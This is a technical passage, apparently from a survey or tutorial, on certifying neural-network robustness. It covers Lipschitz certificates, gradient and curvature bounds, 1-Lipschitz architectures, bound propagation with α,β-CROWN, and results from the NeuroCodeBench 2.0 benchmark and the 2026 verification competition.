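Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues built the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well general software verifiers do this. It contains 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks, each with a property known to be true or false. The researchers ran eight verifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

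All but 10 of the 225 wrong answers were false alarms. The other 10 all came from one tool, PeSCo, which reported unsafe programs as safe. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2023 version had given 295 wrong answers, many of them due to a programming error that the first version of the benchmark exposed.

One group of 108 problems uses networks with two to four inputs and an l2 constant of 1 by design. In the true properties, the output must not exceed its value at the centre of a small box by more than one, two or four times the distance to a corner. In exact arithmetic, a single evaluation of the network proves each of these properties. CBMC solved 55 of the problems, ESBMC 16 and Pinaka 14, and the other five verifiers solved none. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the one-evaluation proof ignores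 rounding, which the verifiers have to model. The benchmark's "safe" labels for this group rest on the same exact-arithmetic argument, so for the tightest of the three limits they are guaranteed only if rounding makes no difference.

Manino and colleagues also translated problems from the VNN-COMP competition into C. For 2 of the 208 problems with known counterexamples, none of the counterexamples worked in the translated program, even though nobody had tried to cause such a disagreement.

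### A checklist for a Lipschitz certificate

1. **Valid K.** Every norm and slope that went into K must be a proved upper bound. A figure from sampled gradients, observed slopes or power iteration doesn't qualify, even after multiplication by a safety factor.
2. **Matching norm.** The distance from each evaluated point to the edge of its box must use the same input norm as K.
3. **Region covered.** The boxes in the search must cover the whole input region, and a regional K must hold on all of it. If K is valid in an l2 ball, the ball has to reach the corners of the box.
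4. **Outward rounding.** The software should round K, distances and error bounds up. It should round the final lower bound down and the final upper bound up.
5. **Same network as deployed.** The certificate must describe the final weights, after any compression to fewer bits, and the arithmetic of the machine that will run them. It must also include the preparation of the input. Many digit classifiers first divide each pixel by 0.3081, the standard deviation of the training images, so a change of 0.1 in a pixel reaches the first layer as a change of about 0.325.

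## What to do when the bounds are too loose

A certificate can meet every item on this checklist and still be too loose to settle the question. If the search would need more evaluations than we can run, we can tighten the bound on each box with the network's derivatives, train a network with a smaller constant, or switch to a verifier that makes more use of the weights.

### Gradient and curvature bounds

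The bound w(c) − K r allows for w falling at its steepest possible rate all the way from c to the edge of the region. The actual slope at c is often much smaller than K, and we can compute it. The slope may change away from c, so we also need to bound how fast it changes. Let K₁ be a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, with all lengths measured in l2. At distance t from c, the slope is at most ‖∇w(c)‖ + K₁t. Integrating from t = 0 to t = r shows that w falls by at most ‖∇w(c)‖ r + ½K₁r².

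The next refinement uses the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes near c. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of −w at c, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. It measures how sharply w can curve downwards at c. Let K₂ be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. On an l2 ball of radius r around c, we then have three lower bounds:

- value bound: w(x) ≥ w(c) − K r
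- gradient bound: w(x) ≥ w(c) − ‖∇w(c)‖ r − ½K₁r²
- curvature bound: w(x) ≥ w(c) − ‖∇w(c)‖ r − ½λr² − ⅙K₂r³

Entesari and Fazlyab state these bounds for the maximum, where the minus signs become plus signs and λ comes from the Hessian of w itself. They also work out when each one helps. The gradient bound is at least as tight as the value bound if

r ≤ 2(K − ‖∇w(c)‖)/K₁,

and the curvature bound is at least as tight as the gradient bound if

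r ≤ 3(K₁ − λ)/K₂.

For example, w(x) = tanh(x) has constants K = 1, K₁ = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 and K₂ = 2. At c = 1, its value is 0.762, its slope is 0.420 and λ is 0.640. The gradient bound is therefore tighter than the value bound for radii below 1.51, and the curvature bound is tighter than the gradient bound for radii below 0.195.

| Radius | Value bound | Gradient bound | Curvature bound | True minimum |
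|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.238 | −1.618 | −4.024 | −0.762 |
| 1 | −0.238 | −0.043 | −0.312 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6616 | 0.7157 | 0.7161 | 0.7163 |

All three bounds are valid at every radius, so we can compute them all and keep the highest.

The radii shrink as the function gets steeper. For tanh(10x), K is 10 times larger, K₁ is 100 times larger and K₂ is 1,000 times larger, so both thresholds are 10 times smaller at the corresponding point. Loose estimates have a similar effect. Entesari and Fazlyab bound K₂ one layer at a time, and one term in their formula contains the cube of the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers combined. If the estimate of that constant is twice as large as necessary, the term is eight times as large.

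On small regions, the gradient bound can be much tighter than the value bound. If we move a distance r from c in the direction opposite the gradient, we reach a value of at most w(c) − ‖∇w(c)‖ r + ½K₁r². This is within K₁r² of the gradient bound, while the value at c is K r above the value bound. With K = K₁ = 10 and a tolerance of 0.001, the gradient bound is close enough on a ball of radius 0.01, but the value bound needs a radius of 0.0001. With two inputs, the larger ball covers 10,000 times the area.

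### Using these bounds on boxes

A search usually works on boxes, and the gradient bound adapts well to them. If the box extends dᵢ from its centre in input i, and d is the vector of these distances, then w can fall by at most

d₁|∂₁w(c)| + … + dₙ|∂ₙw(c)| + ½K₁‖d‖²,

where ∂ᵢw is the partial derivative for input i. An input that hardly affects the output then adds little to the first part of the bound, even if its side of the box is long.

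For the curvature bound, Entesari and Fazlyab multiply entry (i, j) of the Hessian by dᵢdⱼ, then multiply the largest eigenvalue of the result by n/2. On a long, thin box, the factor n can make this looser than the gradient bound, no matter how small the box is. The term ½λ‖d‖² is also valid, because every point of the box is within ‖d‖ of the centre. This term never exceeds the gradient bound's ½K₁‖d‖². We can compute both curvature terms and use the smaller.

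The certificate can fail if the largest eigenvalue is underestimated. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the whole Hessian and all its eigenvalues, which was faster in their tests. For larger networks they suggest power iteration or the related Lanczos method. Both approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so a certificate that uses them would also need a bound on the error.

### HITAB on a quadrotor

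Entesari and Fazlyab built a tool called HITAB on these formulas. It computes all three bounds on each box and keeps the tightest. They tested it on the quadrotor with six state variables, using a controller with tanh activations. The competing method, from *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024), already uses the gradient, so the comparison shows only what curvature adds. The table gives averages over ten runs.

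| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB needed about an eighth as many branches as the gradient method and a third of the time. At 0.001, it needed about a quarter as many branches, but the difference in time was smaller than the variation between runs. Each HITAB branch took 2.6 times as long as a gradient branch at 0.01 and 3.6 times as long at 0.001.

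The saving in branches fell from a factor of 7.6 to 3.7 at the tighter tolerance, although we would expect curvature to help more there because the boxes are smaller. Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain the drop. They ran everything on a CPU and expect a GPU to be much faster.

### Why ReLU networks need something else

ReLU networks have no K₁ on a region where a neuron switches, because the gradient jumps there. For example, ReLU has value 0 and slope 0 at c = −h, but at x = h, a distance of 2h away, its value is h. A gradient bound would therefore need K₁ ≥ 1/(2h), which grows without limit as h approaches 0.

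Sharifi and Fazlyab therefore restrict their gradient method to smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus, but note that the value bound has no such restriction. If we can prove that no ReLU neuron switches inside a box, the network is linear there, so K₁ = 0 and the gradient gives the exact minimum.

### The certified radius

If we can choose the network, we can train it so that a single evaluation gives a useful guarantee. A classifier's prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of M/(√2 K) from the input, where M is the gap between the two highest scores and K is an l2 Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. For K = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.5, this certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28. If we measure both inputs and scores in another lp norm, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This factor is 2 for l∞ and 1 for l1.

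To increase the radius, training has to increase the ratio of M to K. Dividing all the scores by 100 would make both M and K 100 times smaller and leave the radius unchanged. The usual approach is to fix K at 1, which gives a 1-Lipschitz network, and train for large margins.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference on one small photograph. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the photograph of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

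### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product bound proves that the whole network does too. Spectral normalisation achieves this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Training software usually estimates the norm by power iteration, which can underestimate it, so the final certificate needs a proven upper bound on each norm.

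Spectral normalisation limits how much a matrix can stretch its input, but it can also make the matrix shrink some directions a lot. For example, it turns the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1/2). Ten such layers shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 1,024. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, but it has lost almost all its sensitivity to that coordinate, along with any margin that depended on it.

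An orthogonal matrix has WᵀW = I and preserves the length of every vector, so with orthogonal weight matrices it doesn't matter whether the directions of greatest stretch line up from one layer to the next. In ordinary networks, the mismatch between those directions is one of the main reasons the product bound is too loose.

An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to deal with this:

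- A penalty on WᵀW − I during training pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix. It does not guarantee that W gets there, so we still have to compute the norm afterwards.
- A formula can turn any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. For example, set A = θ − θᵀ and W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is the matrix exponential of A. For a 2×2 matrix, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and W is a rotation by the angle a. Training can change a freely, and W remains a rotation.
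- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that every step ends at another orthogonal matrix.

Convolutions are harder because, although we can apply the same formulas to the small matrix at each frequency, the resulting kernel usually covers the whole image. The network then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid convolutions by shifting some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. They prove that with circular padding, a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign.

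The theorem holds only if the image is wide enough compared with the kernel, a condition its statement omits. On an input with three entries, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves the length of every input. For a kernel of width k, an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide is enough.

LipNeXt's optimiser saves time by replacing the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series, and it restores exact orthogonality only once per training epoch. Small errors can compound over many layers. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, and if all 96 had a norm of 1.001, the product bound would be 1.10. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt also uses low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the computation.

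### Why ReLU wastes capacity

Under a limit on K, a network has to use as much of the allowed slope as possible to reach large margins. ReLU gets in the way because an inactive neuron discards any change in its input. Take the function |x|, whose best constant is 1. We can write it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with two ones. Both have an l2 norm of √2. If we divide each by √2 to make the layers 1-Lipschitz, the network computes |x|/2, which has half the original slope.

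GroupSort, which sorts the entries in each group, avoids this loss. Near almost every input, it reorders the entries in a fixed way, so it preserves the length of small changes. With the same normalised first layer and groups of two, it turns (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). An output row of (1/√2, −1/√2) then gives exactly |x|, so the network keeps the full slope while both weight matrices have norm 1.

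Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Anil and colleagues that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof uses l∞ norms and does not immediately extend to the l2 norm.

ReLU can also work if the layer has a suitable residual connection. One such design, the convex potential layer, computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

and is 1-Lipschitz for every θ and b. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, again with the full slope. In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region.

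LipNeXt uses a simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged. If the share is one half, this activation with suitable orthogonal matrices before and after it is equivalent to GroupSort with groups of two.

### Training for margin

A network built to be 1-Lipschitz can still have margins close to zero. To certify a radius of ε for such a network, the margin M, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, must be at least √2 ε. A simple training loss therefore penalises the shortfall, max(0, √2 ε − M), on each example.

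GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest ordinary score plus √2 K ε. The network can certify an input exactly when its highest ordinary score exceeds this extra score, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification. The 2025 paper on block reflector layers, which introduced the network BRONet, uses a loss that stops rewarding increases in margins that are already well above the target. This leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other examples.

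### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unchanged. The following table, based on results reported by Hu and colleagues, compares BRONet (2025) with LipNeXt (2026). Distances are in l2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

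| Dataset | Radius | BRONet clean | BRONet certified | LipNeXt clean | LipNeXt certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Except for LipNeXt on ImageNet, these networks trained on additional images from a generative model. The extra data matters a lot. Without it, LipNeXt's best result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 was 73.2% certified accuracy and 85.0% clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

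The loss of accuracy is moderate on CIFAR-10 and severe on ImageNet. Unconstrained classifiers reach about 99% on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on ImageNet, although the best of them train on far more images. A larger target radius lowers accuracy further. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. Certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network trained with a penalty on its product bound.

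These radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of l2 size 36/255 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. A change of the same l2 size could instead alter only one number, by 36 levels.

This remedy is useful when many predictions need certificates quickly, since each certificate takes a single pass. It doesn't help if we have to verify a network as it is.

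It also suits control, where the lower constant of Entesari and colleagues' retrained controller reduced the branching. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a fixed constant to derive explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives, which greatly speed up its branch and bound search. A Lyapunov function assigns a positive number to each state of a machine and falls as the machine moves, which proves that the machine settles near its target. Multiplying the function by a positive number doesn't affect the proof, so a limit on its constant is less restrictive than for a classifier. Rescaling alone doesn't make verification easier, because it shrinks the margins along with the constant. The paper tests the method on six systems, including a pendulum and a robot arm.

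### How bound propagation uses the weights

A Lipschitz search uses one number, the Lipschitz constant, to describe how the network behaves between evaluations. Bound propagation instead works through the network's weights and biases to compute linear functions that lie below and above its output throughout the box.

We can do this by hand for the three-neuron network,

w(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2), on [0, 3].

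The first neuron is always active, so its output is x. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 2, so its output lies below the line joining its end values, which is 2x/3. The third neuron's output is at least a(x − 2) for any slope a between 0 and 1. For a lower bound on w, we use the upper line for the neuron with weight −2 and the lower line for the neuron with weight 2:

w(x) ≥ x − 4x/3 + 2a(x − 2).

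The right side is linear in x, so its lowest value is at an end of the interval. It equals −4a at x = 0 and 2a − 1 at x = 3. The best choice is a = 1/6, which makes both equal to −2/3. This lower bound is tighter than the value bound from one evaluation at the centre, which is −1 with the best constant, K = 1, and −7.3 with the l2 product bound.

To improve the result, we can split on the second neuron. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 1, the third neuron is inactive too, and w(x) = x ≥ 0. If it is active, then x ≥ 1 and

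w(x) ≥ x − 2(x − 1) + 2a(x − 2) = (2a − 1)(x − 2).

With a = 1/2, this is 0 everywhere. One split has proved that the minimum is exactly 0.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, does the same on a much larger scale. It uses gradients to choose the slopes (the α in its name) and adds each split to the calculation as a constraint with an adjustable multiplier (the β). It processes many parts of the search at once on a GPU.

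With one input, splitting a neuron also splits the input interval, but with thousands of inputs, splitting neurons can create far fewer cases than splitting the input. Halving every side of a box around a CIFAR-10 image creates 2³⁰⁷² smaller boxes, while a small change to the image may leave only a few neurons able to switch on or off. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives this as the reason that ReLU splitting works well for small l2 changes. It also warns that a proof based only on the Lipschitz constant can be far too conservative, though such proofs work well on networks with a small constant.

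### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 verification competition with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for it. The benchmarks included an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million weights.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 solved problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 points. It splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU neurons on large ones. None of the 13 teams mentioned Lipschitz constants when describing how their tool works.

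SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses a gradient search for counterexamples and then bound propagation with optimised slopes. Without splitting, it solved 1,551 problems, about half as many as the winner, though it took part in fewer benchmarks.

Complete proofs can still take a long time. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, including 14% of those for one network.

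In the same test, the best network on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. An l2 certificate needs a radius of 2√3072/255, or about 111/255, to cover the box formed by those changes. LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, even with additional training images. The networks and training methods differ, but the result suggests that l2 certificates are a poor choice for boxes with thousands of inputs.

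### Splitting smooth activations

The obvious place to split a ReLU is 0, because the function is linear on each side. Smooth activations remain curved after any split, so the verifier has to choose both which neuron to split and where.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which extends α,β-CROWN to these functions. GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and looks them up in a table during the search. To choose which neuron to split, it uses the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much each possible split would tighten the bounds on the output.

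The square function shows why splitting helps. On [−1, 1], the closest parallel lines that enclose x² are y = 0 and y = 1, so the gap is 1. After a split at 0, the lines y = x − 1/4 and y = x enclose the function on [0, 1], and the gap is 1/4. Each further halving of the interval divides the gap by four.

Shi and colleagues apply the method to standard networks and to general computations, including the optimal power flow problem, which concerns how to run an electricity grid. For a smooth network with many inputs, this kind of splitting is usually better to try first than HITAB, which has to divide the input box. HITAB has an advantage on a very small box because its bounds use the network's exact gradient at the centre.

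### Where input-space search still fits

Searching the input space remains practical when only a few inputs vary. Several of the competition's benchmarks have two to six varying inputs, including aircraft collision avoidance and controlling small machines. On each box of inputs, the search can try bound propagation, derivatives and a Lipschitz constant, and keep the tightest bound.

A large region is another reason to split the inputs rather than the ReLUs. Bound propagation gets looser as the region grows, and Kuang and colleagues describe it as uninformative on large domains. Most neurons may be able to switch between active and inactive on a large region, so ReLU splitting can involve an enormous number of combinations. A global Lipschitz constant is valid on a region of any size, and the number of boxes depends on K, the margin and the inputs.

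One of the competition's benchmarks is a good candidate for a Lipschitz search. Its two-level lattice networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Each network computes a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Taking a maximum or minimum never raises the Lipschitz constant, so the constant of the steepest linear function is a valid K for the whole network, with no product over layers. If the l∞ constant is 10 and the output is 0.1 above the threshold everywhere, each evaluation proves the property on a square of side 0.02. A grid of 200 × 200 = 40,000 evaluations covers the whole region.

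A Lipschitz search can also handle layers that a verifier doesn't support. α,β-CROWN accepts a wide range of layers, but some tools accept only a few types. For a Lipschitz search, we need to evaluate the layer and prove a Lipschitz constant for it. Suppose a robot's software replaces each command from its neural network with the nearest command in a permitted set. The software may find that command by solving an optimisation problem, and a verifier might have no linear bounds for this step. But if the permitted set is convex, the step has an l2 constant of 1, however the software computes it.
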